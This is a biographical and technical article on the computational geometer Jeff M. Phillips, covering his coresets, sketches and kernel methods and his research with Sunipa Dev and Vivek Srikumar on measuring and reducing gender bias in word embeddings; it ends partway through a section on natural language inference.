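# Jeff M. Phillips, computational geometer at the University of Utah

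## Education, posts and mathematical background

Jeff M. Phillips is a computer scientist and professor in the Kahlert School of Computing at the University of Utah, where he directs the Utah Center for Data Science. His field is computational geometry, the design of algorithms for points, lines and shapes, and much of his work treats large data sets as clouds of points. He comes up in discussions of bias in artificial intelligence because language software stores each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, which can be treated as a point in space. A social attribute like gender can appear as a direction in that space, and removing a direction from a set of points is a geometry problem. Phillips and his doctoral student Sunipa Dev worked on word vectors from 2018, and later worked with their Utah colleague Vivek Srikumar to measure and reduce this bias.

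By then he had been publishing for sixteen years, on subjects as far apart as knots, spacecraft and disease maps.

### Career

Phillips earned a BS in computer science and a BA in mathematics from Rice University in 2003. He had worked there as a research assistant since 2000 under the roboticist Lydia Kavraki, who studied motion planning, the problem of finding a path that takes a robot from one position to another without collisions or movements it cannot make. In his first paper, written with Kavraki and Andrew Ladd in 2002, he simulated knot tying. He then worked with Kavraki and Nazareth Bedrossian of Draper Laboratory on randomized methods for planning how one spacecraft approaches and docks with another. He also worked at Draper in 2002 and 2003. The University of Utah's faculty page lists talks on the docking research at Draper in September 2002 and at NASA's Johnson Space Center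 in August 2003.

In his doctoral thesis, *Small and Stable Descriptors of Distributions for Geometric Statistical Problems*, Phillips (2009) wrote that at Rice, Kavraki introduced him to research and Ladd's enthusiasm convinced him to go to graduate school. The subject he worked on there may also have a link to his later work, since motion planners commonly describe the whole state of a machine as one point in a space of many dimensions.

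He went to Duke University, turning down a four-year Draper fellowship, and studied under the computational geometer Pankaj Agarwal. In 2005 he spent a summer and a winter interning at AT&T's research laboratory with Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who became his co-author, sat on his thesis committee and later served as his postdoctoral mentor. Phillips won the best student paper award at the International Colloquium on Automata, Languages and Programming in 2008 for a single-author paper on summarizing terrains, and he defended his thesis in January 2009.

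A two-year Computing Innovation Fellowship, one of 60 for new computer science graduates across the United States, took him to Utah that year. He has stayed. In the autumn of 2011 he became an assistant professor, and in 2014 he won a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for faculty early in their careers. Phillips, in a CV of February 2021, gives its title as "Foundations for Geometric Analysis of Noisy Data" and its value as $522,135 over five years. Tenure followed in 2017 and the full professorship in the summer of 2023. (The CV predates that promotion and has him as an associate professor, as does an old biographical note at the foot of his homepage.)

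Phillips has spent a good part of his time at Utah building institutions. He created a graduate certificate in big data in 2014, and from 2017 he led the creation of a bachelor's degree in data science, which opened in autumn 2019 with him as its director. The degree had 76 students by autumn 2022, according to Utah Data Science Hub's *Strengths and Aspirations*. The university's Academic Senate also approved the Utah Center for Data Science in autumn 2019, with Phillips as founding director (Utah Center for Data Science, 2019). Srikumar is one of its core members. The centre's current list of members includes "the geometry of language models" among Phillips's recent interests, along with spatial statistics, kernel methods and streaming algorithms.

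Phillips developed his textbook, *Mathematical Foundations for Data Analysis* (Springer, 2021), from his lecture notes for two Utah courses, an early undergraduate one on the mathematics of data and a more advanced one on data mining. He built it around small worked examples and geometric pictures, and included boxes on ethical questions. Gurney (2021), reviewing it for the Mathematical Association of America, wrote that he had always found the mathematics of data science "rather simplistic" and that the book had changed his mind.

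Phillips's homepage also lists his posts outside Utah. He co-chaired the programme committee of the 2024 Symposium on Computational Geometry, the main conference of his field, and spent that academic year on sabbatical in Leipzig. Since 2016 he has helped run a recurring workshop on geometry and machine learning alongside the same conference. He is also an AI lead for the NSF-Simons AI Institute for Cosmic Origins (CosmicAI).

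### The hunting of the bump

During his AT&T internship, Phillips worked on a representative problem in computational geometry: how to find the part of a map where the data are most anomalous. Agarwal, Phillips and Venkatasubramanian (2005) presented their answer, *The Hunting of the Bump*, at the Symposium on Discrete Algorithms in January 2006. This Agarwal is Deepak Agarwal of AT&T, not Phillips's adviser at Duke.

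Suppose a health agency has a map of *n* places, with the number of people at each and the number who have fallen ill. Looking for the area with the most cases is no use, because it will usually turn out to be the biggest city. The agency wants a region that holds more of the cases than its population would lead anyone to expect. For a region, let *m* be its share of all the cases and *b* its share of all the people. A discrepancy function turns the pair (*m*, *b*) into a score for how surprising the region is. The usual one for disease counts is the scan statistic of Martin Kulldorff, which comes from a likelihood ratio test. For regions where *m* is larger than *b* it is, up to a constant factor,

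d(m, b) = m ln(m/b) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − b)).

A region with 10% of the people and 20% of the cases scores about 0.044. A region with 50% of the people and 60% of the cases has the same ten-point surplus but scores only 0.020, because that surplus is less remarkable in a larger population.

The next task is to find the highest-scoring rectangle with sides parallel to the edges of the map. Sliding each side inwards until it touches a data point doesn't change which points lie inside, so four data points fix the rectangle and there are on the order of *n*⁴ candidates, or 10¹⁶ for 10,000 places. Statisticians then repeat the whole search on many sets of randomly generated data to learn whether the highest-scoring region could have arisen by chance.

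A much faster method already existed for simpler, linear scores, which have the form αm + βb + γ. It finds the best rectangle in about *n*² log *n* steps. David Dobkin, Dimitrios Gunopulos and Wolfgang Maass had done this in 1995 for the difference between red and blue points. Their algorithm fixes the top and bottom of the rectangle, then finds the best interval in the strip between them. It uses a tree to update that interval as the strip widens and takes in points one at a time.

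Kulldorff's score is a convex function of (*m*, *b*), so its graph curves upwards like a bowl. Agarwal and colleagues approximate the bowl with planes that touch it from below, each of which is a linear score. They choose enough planes that the highest one at any point is within a small error ε of the bowl. They then run the fast search once for each plane and keep the best rectangle. Its score is at most ε below the true maximum, because no rectangle's real score is more than ε above the highest plane at that point. About (1/ε) log *n* planes are enough, which brings the total to (1/ε) *n*² log² *n* steps. The argument only covers regions that hold at least a minimal share of people and cases, because the score can grow without limit when those shares are near zero.

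The theorem alone doesn't make clear how much this helped in practice. Daniel Neill and Andrew Moore had an exact search that discards hopeless regions early and runs quickly on most data sets, though its worst case is still *n*⁴. The reduction itself is probably the lasting contribution. It separates the score from the shape, so anyone who can maximize a linear score over discs, for example, can also approximately maximize any convex score over them. Phillips returned to the problem with Matheny more than a decade later. Their paper *Computing Approximate Statistical Discrepancy* (2018) gave general approximation algorithms for a wide class of shapes, working with red and blue points.

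### The doctoral thesis

The bump paper went into the last chapter of the thesis, whose larger aim was to replace a big data set with a small summary that gives nearly the same answers. Phillips calls such a summary a coreset when it consists of points. "Small" means that the summary's size depends on the error its user will accept, not on the size of the original data.

Phillips illustrates this with the location of every household in the United States. With 99% probability, a random sample of about 10,000 households gives the fraction within a given distance of a given place to within 0.02, for all places and distances at once. The same sample size would work for all the households in the world. That result was already known. Phillips contributed a construction for questions about rectangles that needs roughly 1/ε points instead of 1/ε² for an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For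 ε = 0.02, that is 50 points instead of 2,500.

"Stable", the other adjective in the title, means that a small change in the data makes only a small change in the summary, which matters when tracking moving objects. Another chapter covers uncertain data, such as heights measured by laser from a small plane. In that chapter, each point becomes a probability distribution, and so does the answer to any question about the points.

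One of the thesis's examples leads directly to the mathematics of the later work. Each baseball player is represented by a point (*b*, *s*), where *b* is his on-base percentage and *s* his slugging percentage. A popular statistic adds the two, but someone who thinks getting on base is worth γ times as much would compute γ*b* + *s* instead. Each such weighting corresponds to a direction in the plane, and the best player under it is the one whose point lies farthest in that direction. The same reasoning applies to twenty statistics per player, with points in twenty dimensions.

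### Inner products, projections and singular vectors

The sum γb + s is an inner product. For two vectors x and y with *d* coordinates each, the inner product is

⟨x, y⟩ = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d,

a single number. Phillips (2016), in lecture notes for his undergraduate course, called it "one of my favorite mathematical operations". It carries a lot of geometry for so little arithmetic. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length. If v is a unit vector, one of length 1, then ⟨v, w⟩ measures how far w reaches in the direction of v. It is zero when the two stand at right angles and negative when w points the other way.

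Orthogonal projection, in the sense that matters for the debiasing work, removes from a vector the part that lies along a chosen direction. For a unit vector v the rule is

w′ = w − ⟨v, w⟩ v.

The vector v = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Its inner product with w = (2, 1) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part of w to remove is 2v = (1.2, 1.6). This leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose inner product with v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing along v is left. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared lengths of the removed part and the remainder, 4 and 1, add up to the squared length of w, which is 5.

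The operation has no inverse. The vector (2.6, 1.8) has an inner product of 3 with v, and subtracting 3v leaves (0.8, −0.6) again, because this vector and the earlier one differ only along v. In the plane, projecting a whole data set this way puts every point on a line. In 300 dimensions, it removes only one dimension, which is often harmless if v was the right direction.

The remaining step is to choose v. One candidate comes from the mean, the coordinate-by-coordinate average of a set of vectors. For example, the mean of (2, 1) and (4, 3) is (3, 2). The mean is quick to compute and easy to interpret, but a single point placed far enough away can move it anywhere.

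Another candidate is the top singular vector, the direction along which a set of vectors has the largest total squared length. It is the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of ⟨v, w⟩² over all the vectors w. By Pythagoras, the rest of each vector's squared length is its squared distance from the line through v, so v also gives the line through the origin that fits the points best. Its sign is arbitrary, since v and −v give the same sum. Because everything is measured from the origin, a tight cloud of points far from it yields a direction that points at the cloud. Analysts who care about the spread of the data subtract the mean first, which makes the method principal component analysis.

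The top singular vector of a set of points can give a direction when the mean gives none. For example, the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have their mean at the origin. Their total squared length is 18 along (1, 0) and 2 along (0, 1), so the top singular vector is (1, 0). Projecting the points off this vector moves the first two to the origin and leaves the other two where they were.

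## Data summaries, coresets and kernel methods

A coreset's guarantee specifies a family of questions, a bound on the error of the answers, and the coreset's size. The household sample in Phillips's thesis, for example, had such a guarantee for circles on a map. The size needed depends on the family of questions, and some families have no small coreset. Phillips (2016), in the handbook survey *Coresets and Sketches*, gives the example of fitting two lines to points in space so that the farthest point is as close to a line as possible. Sariel Har-Peled had shown that for some data, any coreset for this problem must grow in proportion to the data.

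A coreset usually consists of points from the data, sometimes with weights, so the program that analysed the full data can run on it unchanged. A sketch is a compact data structure that supports approximate answers and need not contain any data points. One of the oldest sketches, published by Misra and Gries in 1982, finds frequent items in a long stream with a fixed number of labelled counters. When an item arrives, its counter goes up by one. If the item has no counter, it takes over one at zero, and if no counter is at zero, every counter goes down by one. With two counters and the stream A, A, B, A, C, the sketch ends with a count of 2 for A, whose true count is 3. Each such decrease cancels three items, the new one and one from each counter, so no count can be too low by more than a third of the stream's length.

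The distinction between the two is not strict, and some summaries fit both definitions. Jubran, Maalouf and Feldman complained in *Introduction to Coresets* (2019) of "many inconsistent definitions of coresets in the papers".

### Summaries that merge

Large data sets often sit on many machines, and sending everything to one of them is slow. Each machine can instead send a summary of its share, but the summaries then have to be combined. The obvious way to combine two summaries is to take their union, which doubles the size, and then shrink the result, which adds error. Combining summaries from 1,024 machines in pairs takes ten rounds, so if every shrinking adds one percentage point of error, the final summary has ten percentage points of error.

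In *Mergeable Summaries* (2012), Phillips, his doctoral adviser Pankaj Agarwal and four colleagues studied summaries that can be merged when data is spread across machines. Merging two summaries of separate data sets must produce one that is no larger than the larger of the two, with an error no greater than the greater of the two, so neither size nor error grows with the number of machines. The counting sketch meets these conditions. Merging two copies with two counters each involves adding the counters that share a label, which leaves up to four, then subtracting the third-highest count from each and dropping any that fall to zero or below.

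Phillips explains in the survey that without this property, one can compensate by starting with somewhat larger summaries or delaying some of the shrinking.

### Kernels and the distance between two sets

A kernel is a function K that scores the similarity of two points. The Gaussian kernel K(x, p) = exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between x and p, is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Averaging it over a data set P of *n* points gives the kernel density estimate:

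KDE_P(x) = (1/n) × the sum of K(x, p) over all p in P.

A kernel density estimate is a smooth surface that is higher where the data are denser. Unlike a histogram, it does not depend on where the analyst puts the bin edges. However, it is slow to compute for large data sets because finding its height at a single location requires all *n* points.

Kernels also give a way to compare two data sets. Let k(P, Q) be the average of K(p, q) over all pairs with p from P and q from Q. The kernel distance D, which machine-learning researchers often call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

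D²(P, Q) = k(P, P) + k(Q, Q) − 2k(P, Q).

The first two terms measure how tightly each set clusters, and the last measures how similar the two sets are. If P and Q are single points one unit apart, k(P, P) and k(Q, Q) are both 1 and k(P, Q) is exp(−1/2), or about 0.607, so D² is about 0.787 and D is about 0.89. D stays below √2, or about 1.41, however far apart the points move. One outlier among a thousand points therefore can't shift the distance much, though it could shift an ordinary mean a lot.

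The plain inner product ⟨p, q⟩ can also serve as the kernel. Its average over all pairs is the inner product of the two means, which makes the formula

D² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩ = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖².

In this case the kernel distance is simply the distance between the two means, the length of the difference-of-means vector.

The Gaussian kernel, like most kernels used in machine learning, is positive definite. For every such kernel K, there is a map φ that turns points into vectors, possibly with infinitely many coordinates, so that K(x, p) = ⟨φ(x), φ(p)⟩. D is again the distance between means, but now of the mapped points, so it can distinguish sets whose ordinary means are the same. For example, the pair (1, 0), (−1, 0) and the pair (0, 1), (0, −1) both have their mean at the origin, so the inner-product distance between them is zero. Under the Gaussian kernel it is about 0.63.

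### Coresets for kernel density estimates

A coreset for a kernel density estimate is a subset of the data whose own estimate is within ε of the original at every point. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimate always lies between 0 and 1, so a 1% error means ε = 0.01.

Phillips's work on the problem began with Sarang Joshi, Raj Varma Kommaraju and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, in *Comparing Distributions and Shapes using the Kernel Distance* (2010). The places where a Gaussian kernel exceeds a given height form a disc, or a ball in higher dimensions. They proved that a sample accurate to within ε for every ball is equally accurate for the kernel. A random sample on the order of d/ε² points is therefore enough in *d* dimensions. For the plane at 1% error that is about 20,000 points. (Unless noted, the sizes here set the unknown constant factor to 1, so they are good for comparison and not as recipes.)

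In *ε-Samples for Kernels* (2011), presented at the Symposium on Discrete Algorithms in 2013, Phillips showed that kernels are easier than balls. Moving a point slightly across the edge of a disc changes the count by a whole point, but a kernel has no such edge, so a small move makes a small change. His algorithm pairs up the points so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, tosses a coin for each pair to decide which partner to keep, and repeats on the survivors. Partners tend to be close, so either can reasonably replace the other.

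In the plane this needs on the order of (1/ε)√log(1/ε) points, or about 215 at 1% error, whereas the best bound for discs gave about 1,300. The advantage shrinks in higher dimensions. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the size grows like (1/ε)^(2d/(d + 2)), and the exponent approaches 2, the same as for random sampling, as *d* rises.

Phillips then wrote two papers with Wai Ming Tai at Utah, which both appeared at conferences in 2018. In *Improved Coresets for Kernel Density Estimates*, Phillips and Tai (2017) analysed a greedy method called kernel herding. It builds the coreset one point at a time, always adding the point whose mapped vector φ(p) best offsets the error so far. The accumulated error after *t* steps is *t* times the vector from the true mean to the coreset's mean in the larger space. The deviations of all the points from the true mean average to zero, so there is always a point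 whose deviation is at right angles to this error or against it. Each step therefore adds at most 2 to the squared length of the accumulated error. After *t* steps the distance between the two means is at most √(2/t), which reaches ε at t = 2/ε².

That is 20,000 points for a 1% error, and here the constant is exact. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, the spread of the data or the width of the kernel. Earlier analyses of the method needed weighted points or left a data-dependent quantity in the bound. The paper also gave a much smaller coreset for Gaussian kernels when the dimension is low and fixed, by reducing the problem to the axis-parallel rectangles studied in the thesis.

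*Near-Optimal Coresets of Kernel Density Estimates* (Phillips and Tai, 2018) covers the dimensions in between. The coreset size is on the order of (1/ε)√(d log(1/ε)), which at 1% error is about 370 points in three dimensions and 2,100 in a hundred. The method again halves the set repeatedly, each time giving every point a sign, +1 or −1, and dropping one of the two groups. The change in the density estimate at x is the signed sum of the kernel values K(x, p) over the points p, divided by the number of points. Because the kernel is positive definite, its values are inner products of unit vectors, and a theorem of Wojciech Banaszczyk guarantees that some choice of signs keeps such sums small. Phillips and Tai apply the theorem on a fine grid of locations, which is enough because the estimate can't change much between them.

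They also proved a lower bound on coreset size that matches their upper bound to within a factor of √log(1/ε), about 2.1 at 1% error. A simple lower bound comes from 99 points very far apart. Each contributes 1/99 to the surface at its own location, so leaving out any one creates an error above 1%. Phillips and Tai replaced the single points with distant groups of *d* points, all equally far from one another within a group. A coreset that keeps half of a group makes the surface too high near that half. The coreset therefore needs at least on the order of √d/ε points until *d* reaches 1/ε², or 10,000 dimensions at 1% error, and on the order of 1/ε² points from there on.

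Karnin and Liberty have since announced, in *Discrepancy, Coresets, and Sketches in Machine Learning* (2019), that they had removed that factor. In *Optimal Coreset for Gaussian Kernel Density Estimation* (2020), Tai pointed out that their proof needs all the data and query points to lie in a ball of fixed radius, while the lower bounds use points spread far apart. He removed the factor for the Gaussian kernel in any fixed dimension, with a coreset size on the order of 1/ε, but the hidden constant grows exponentially with the dimension. Most recently, Bozzai and Rothvoss replaced √log(1/ε) with √log log(1/ε) for Gaussian and Laplacian kernels on bounded data, in *Stronger Coreset Bounds for Kernel Density Estimators via Chaining* (2023). At 1% error, this lowers the factor from 2.1 to 1.2. The theoretical question is nearly settled, and the remaining gains are too small to matter much in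 practice.

The guarantee limits absolute error, so a coreset with 1% error may give zero where the true height of the surface is 0.002. The surface is about that low across much of a high-dimensional space. A small surface error also doesn't ensure an equally small kernel distance. Phillips and Tai showed that if the kernel distance D between the data and the coreset is at most ε, the surfaces differ by at most ε everywhere, but a surface error of ε only guarantees that D is at most √(2ε), or 0.14 for a 1% error.

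The bounds also compare the coreset with the data and do not address how well the data represent the population they were drawn from. Turner, Liu and Rigollet (2020) studied this question in *A Statistical Perspective on Coreset Density Estimation* and found that density estimates from practical coresets come close to the best achievable accuracy for a large class of smooth densities.

Phillips has extended this work to scientific visualization. In kernel regression, each data point carries a value, such as a temperature, and the estimate at x is the average of those values weighted by K(x, p). He published a first paper on coresets for kernel regression with Yan Zheng in 2017. In April 2026, Weiran Lyu, Nathaniel Gorski, Phillips and Bei Wang won a best-paper award at the IEEE PacificVis conference for *A Topology-Preserving Coreset for Kernel Regression in Scientific Visualization*. Topology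 here means features like peaks and valleys and how they connect. An error bound that holds everywhere helps preserve these features, because if two surfaces never differ by more than ε, a peak in one that rises more than 2ε above the passes around it can't be missing from the other. Kernel regression is harder than density estimation in one respect, because it divides by the density, so small errors grow where the data are sparse.

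### Frequent Directions

Phillips's other best-known summary is a sketch for tables of numbers. Each of the *n* rows is a point with *d* coordinates, and the sketch estimates the rows' total squared length along any given direction. The top singular vector is the direction in which this total is largest. Computing the singular vectors exactly takes on the order of nd² steps, which is slow for big tables.

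Edo Liberty introduced the Frequent Directions algorithm in 2013. Mina Ghashami and Phillips proved stronger guarantees for it in 2014, and the three of them and David Woodruff combined the results in a 2016 journal paper. The algorithm reads the data once and keeps a small table with ℓ rows:

1. Copy rows of data into the small table until it is full.
2. Compute the table's singular vectors and the total squared length along each. Replace the rows with these vectors, scaled to have those squared lengths. This leaves the total along every direction unchanged.
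3. Subtract the smallest of the squared lengths from all of them. At least one row becomes zero.
4. Put the next row of data in the free place and go back to step 2.

With ℓ = 2 and data rows (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), the first two rows fill the sketch, with squared lengths 9 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each leaves 8 and 0. The third row goes into the empty row with squared length 4, and subtracting 4 from each leaves 4 and 0. The sketch then gives 4 along the first axis and 0 along the second, but the true values are 9 and 5. Both estimates are too low by 5, the sum of the two amounts subtracted.

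The idea is the same as in the Misra–Gries sketch, with directions instead of items. A subtraction of *s* lowers the total along any direction by at most *s*, but it removes ℓ × *s* from the whole table. The amount removed can't exceed the total squared length of the data, so the subtractions add up to at most that total divided by ℓ. In the example, the bound is 14/2 = 7, and the actual error was 5. With 100 rows, the error is at most 1% of the total for every direction and every data set. The sketch never overestimates, and it has no chance of failure because it uses no randomness.

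The bound is tighter for data that lie near a subspace of *k* dimensions. Phillips states in the survey that with k + 1/ε rows, the error is at most ε times the data's squared length outside the best such subspace. For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, that takes 110 rows. With k + k/ε rows, or 1,010, the sketch also yields a *k*-dimensional subspace for which the squared length outside it is within 1% of the smallest possible. Sampling rows at random with carefully chosen probabilities needs on the order of (k/ε²) log k rows for a comparable result, or about 230,000. Some row-selection methods match the k/ε rate, but not in a single pass over the data.

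A drawback is that each row of the sketch combines many data rows, so it doesn't correspond to an actual customer or document. If the data spread evenly over 300 dimensions, each direction holds 1/300 of the total squared length, which is less than the error that a 100-row sketch allows. The guarantee also covers only squared lengths, so when the two directions with the largest squared lengths are nearly equal, the top singular vector of the sketch can point far from that of the data, even though it captures almost as much squared length.

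### Classification in high dimensions

Phillips's recent coreset work concerns linear classifiers. Such a classifier is a vector w that sorts points by the sign of ⟨x, w⟩, and training means finding the w with the smallest average loss. In logistic regression, after flipping the sign of each point with a negative label, the loss of a point x is log(1 + e^(−⟨x, w⟩)). This loss is near zero for points well on the correct side and grows steadily on the wrong side. A coreset must reproduce the average loss to within a factor of 1 ± ε for every w.

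Alexander Munteanu and colleagues showed in 2018 that for some data sets a coreset must include every point. Suppose that for each point there is a classifier that misclassifies only that point. Making the classifier's weight vector w longer pushes the losses of the other points towards zero, while the loss of the misclassified point keeps growing. A coreset without that point would therefore give a total loss near zero.

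Practitioners usually discourage long vectors anyway, by adding a penalty of ‖w‖²/k to the loss. Alishahi and Phillips (2024) proved in *No Dimensional Sampling Coresets for Classification* that with this penalty, if the points lie within distance 1 of the origin, a uniform random sample on the order of k³/ε² points is enough for several common losses, whatever the dimension. The best earlier bound was on the order of (dk/ε²) log k. For k = 10, a 10% error and 1,000 dimensions, the new bound gives 100,000 points and the old one 2.3 million. The result also holds for points drawn from an unknown distribution, so it indicates how much data to collect.

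The bound's weakness is its dependence on the cube of *k*, because *k* grows as the penalty weakens. With a million data points and *k* = 1,000, the bound requires more points than the data set contains. The older bound is better for large *k* and few dimensions. In May 2026 Alishahi and Phillips, joined by Munteanu and Simon Omlor, returned to the problem in the preprint *Optimal Dimension-Free Sampling for Regularized Classification*.

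Phillips also lists a June 2026 paper with Munteanu and Omlor at the Symposium on Computational Geometry, *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. A hardness result is compatible with a small sample because sampling reduces the number of points but not their dimension.

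## Bias in word embeddings, with Sunipa Dev and Vivek Srikumar

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, learned from the contexts in which the word appears. The two programs that made embeddings popular, word2vec and GloVe, typically give each word 300 coordinates. Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, and some differences between vectors also carry meaning. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is roughly the same as "king" minus "queen". An embedding can therefore complete the analogy by adding that difference to "queen", which gives a vector near "king".

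Embeddings complete stereotyped analogies in the same way. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that an embedding trained on news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". A year later Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan showed that embeddings associate women's names more with family and men's names more with careers. A program that uses word vectors to rank job applications can inherit these associations.

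### From alignment to bias

Before studying bias, Phillips and Dev worked on aligning word embeddings. The coordinates in an embedding mean nothing by themselves. Rotating an embedding changes its coordinates but preserves all distances and angles, so two embeddings of the same vocabulary can place the same words close together and still have very different coordinates. Dev, Hassan and Phillips (2018) showed in *Closed Form Word Embedding Alignment* how to find the rotation that brings one embedding as close as possible to another.

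Each word has a row vector a in one embedding and b in the other. The task is to find the rotation R that minimizes the sum of ‖a − bR‖² over all words. Since a rotation doesn't change lengths, this is the same as maximizing the sum of the inner products ⟨a, bR⟩. Researchers in computer vision and robotics solved this in the 1980s for three-dimensional shapes, and one of their solutions works in any number of dimensions. For each word, this solution multiplies every coordinate of b by every coordinate of a to get a 300 × 300 table, then adds up the tables. Singular value decomposition factors the total into USVᵀ, and the best rotation is UVᵀ. Dev and colleagues also proved that rescaling one embedding to fit the other leaves this rotation unchanged.

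They tried it on 5,000 common English words and their Spanish translations. Before alignment, no word had its translation as its nearest neighbour. Afterwards 49% did, and 82% had it among their ten nearest. They had computed the rotation from these same words, so new words would be a harder test.

The bias paper followed in January 2019. Phillips did part of the work on it while visiting the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. He and Dev used the same default embedding as before, GloVe vectors for the 100,000 most frequent words in 4.57 billion words of Wikipedia text. The alignment paper had already given "man" minus "woman" as an example of a meaningful direction. The dates, data and methods suggest that the alignment work led to the bias work, but this is an inference, as is any account of Phillips's motives based on the same evidence.

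In her dissertation, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020), Dev presented alignment and bias as parts of one study of how sets of points lie relative to each other, where a concept sits among them, and how to separate two concepts. Phillips chaired her committee, which included Srikumar, Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Phillips's mentor since his AT&T internship) and Kai-Wei Chang, a co-author of Bolukbasi's paper. Dev credits Venkatasubramanian with introducing her to a "holistic understanding of the pursuit of responsible AI". He did not co-author the alignment paper or the debiasing papers that followed, so his influence on them was probably indirect.

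### Projecting every word

In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) found the gender direction in two ways. The first, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, subtracts one vector from the other in pairs like "he" and "she", then takes the top singular vector of the differences. Their alternative uses ten common male names and ten common female names, excluding ambiguous ones like Hope. Because names don't form natural pairs, they used the difference of means, subtracting the average male name vector from the average female name vector and scaling the result to length 1. The two directions have an inner product of 0.809, so they are about 36 degrees apart.

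Whichever direction they use, they then remove every word vector's component along it by orthogonal projection. They call this method linear projection.

Bolukbasi's method, Hard Debiasing, applies the same projection more selectively. Crowd workers and dictionaries supply a list of words that are gendered by definition, and a classifier extends it to the whole vocabulary. Words on the list keep their gender. The method projects the other words and rescales them to length 1. It then repositions pairs like "man" and "woman" so that both are equally far from every neutral word. Dev and Phillips point out that the two words differ in more than gender, since "man" can also mean humankind or serve as an exclamation. Their method preserves these differences and needs no list of protected words.

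They compared the methods with several tests. For the coherence test, they ranked professions by similarity to the average male word and then to the average female word, and measured how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. The analogy quality test uses questions like "man is to woman as doctor is to what?" and counts an answer as correct if it is a synonym or plural of "doctor". Caliskan's Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures how much more strongly male words are associated with career words, and female words with family words, than the other way round. A score of zero means no such association. The last two rows of the table show whether the embedding still works for ordinary purposes.

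| Test | Before | Hard Debiasing | Projection (word pairs) | Projection (names) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, tested on word pairs | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.996 | 0.943 |
| Coherence, tested on names | 0.832 | 0.968 | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| Analogy quality | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.283 | 0.291 |
| WEAT (lower is better) | 1.623 | 1.221 | 1.233 | 1.219 |
| Word similarity | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| Google analogies | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.565 | 0.584 |

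Both near-perfect coherence scores come from tests on the same words that were used to find the direction. Projecting off the difference between two means makes the means coincide, so a score close to 1 on those words is almost automatic. When the test and the direction use different words, projection scores higher than Hard Debiasing once (0.943 against 0.917) and lower once (0.935 against 0.968). The methods perform about the same on WEAT.

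Projection does clearly better on analogy quality. The answer to the doctor question changes from "nurse" in the original embedding to "physician" after projection. This is probably partly because projection brings "man" and "woman" closer together, so adding their difference to "doctor" changes it little. Projection also damages word similarity much less than Hard Debiasing does, though with word pairs it lowers accuracy on ordinary analogies almost as much. The main argument for projection is that it gets comparable results with a one-line formula.

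Dev and Phillips also tried changing the text before training by randomly swapping words like "he" and "she". Swapping with probability one half lowered the WEAT score to 1.164, further than projection did. But coherence on names fell from 0.832 to 0.714, since names in the text kept their old associations.

They also used names to handle attributes that have no convenient word pairs. They took the direction from half of a set of names and tested on the other half, measuring associations with pleasant and unpleasant words. Projection lowered the WEAT score from 1.803 to 0.425 for European-American against African-American names, but only from 0.915 to 0.704 for names typical of younger and older people.

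### What projection leaves behind

Two months after the bias paper, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that debiasing methods mostly hide gender bias. They tested Hard Debiasing and a version of GloVe trained to confine gender to one coordinate. After Hard Debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one direction hardly changes the similarity between most pairs of words, so words with the same stereotype stay close to each other.

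To show this, they took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding, excluding inherently gendered ones like "mother", and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the original leanings with 92.5% accuracy after Hard Debiasing, against 99.9% before. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the leanings of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9% after Hard Debiasing, down from 98.3%, and 96.5% for the specially trained GloVe.

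Gonen and Goldberg did not test the simpler method of projecting every word. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) replied in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* that this method avoids the problem because it treats all categories of words the same. That doesn't seem to answer the objection, because the words in the clustering experiment were ones that Hard Debiasing also projects. Apart from the rescaling, "nurse" and "receptionist" get the same treatment under both methods, and projecting "mother" as well doesn't move them apart.

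The same four authors were soon more cautious. In *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020), they accept that removing a subspace can leave residual bias, though they also cite a comparison by Anne Lauscher and colleagues in which simple projection left the least. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) offer a more direct remedy. They train a classifier to separate male-leaning from female-leaning words, project off the direction it relies on, and repeat. The OSCaR experiments used 35 rounds of this method, and the need for so many suggests that gender information is spread well beyond a single direction.

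### Measuring bias by its consequences

Distances inside an embedding matter only if they affect the programs that use it. Those programs pass word vectors through several more layers of computation, so a better WEAT score doesn't necessarily mean fairer results. Srikumar's field, natural language processing, had a suitable test for the fairness of those results. Dev thanks him for teaching her "the right way to think about language tools". He and Tao Li, also at Utah, wrote the 2019 paper on biased inferences with Dev and Phillips, and it was presented at the AAAI conference in February 2020.

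The test is natural language inference, in which a program decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. "The driver owns a cabinet" doesn't specify the driver's gender, so it is neutral towards both "The man owns a cabinet" and "The woman owns a cabinet". A model using GloVe vectors gave a probability of 0.497 for entailment with the sentence about the man, and 0.654 for contradiction with the one about the woman.

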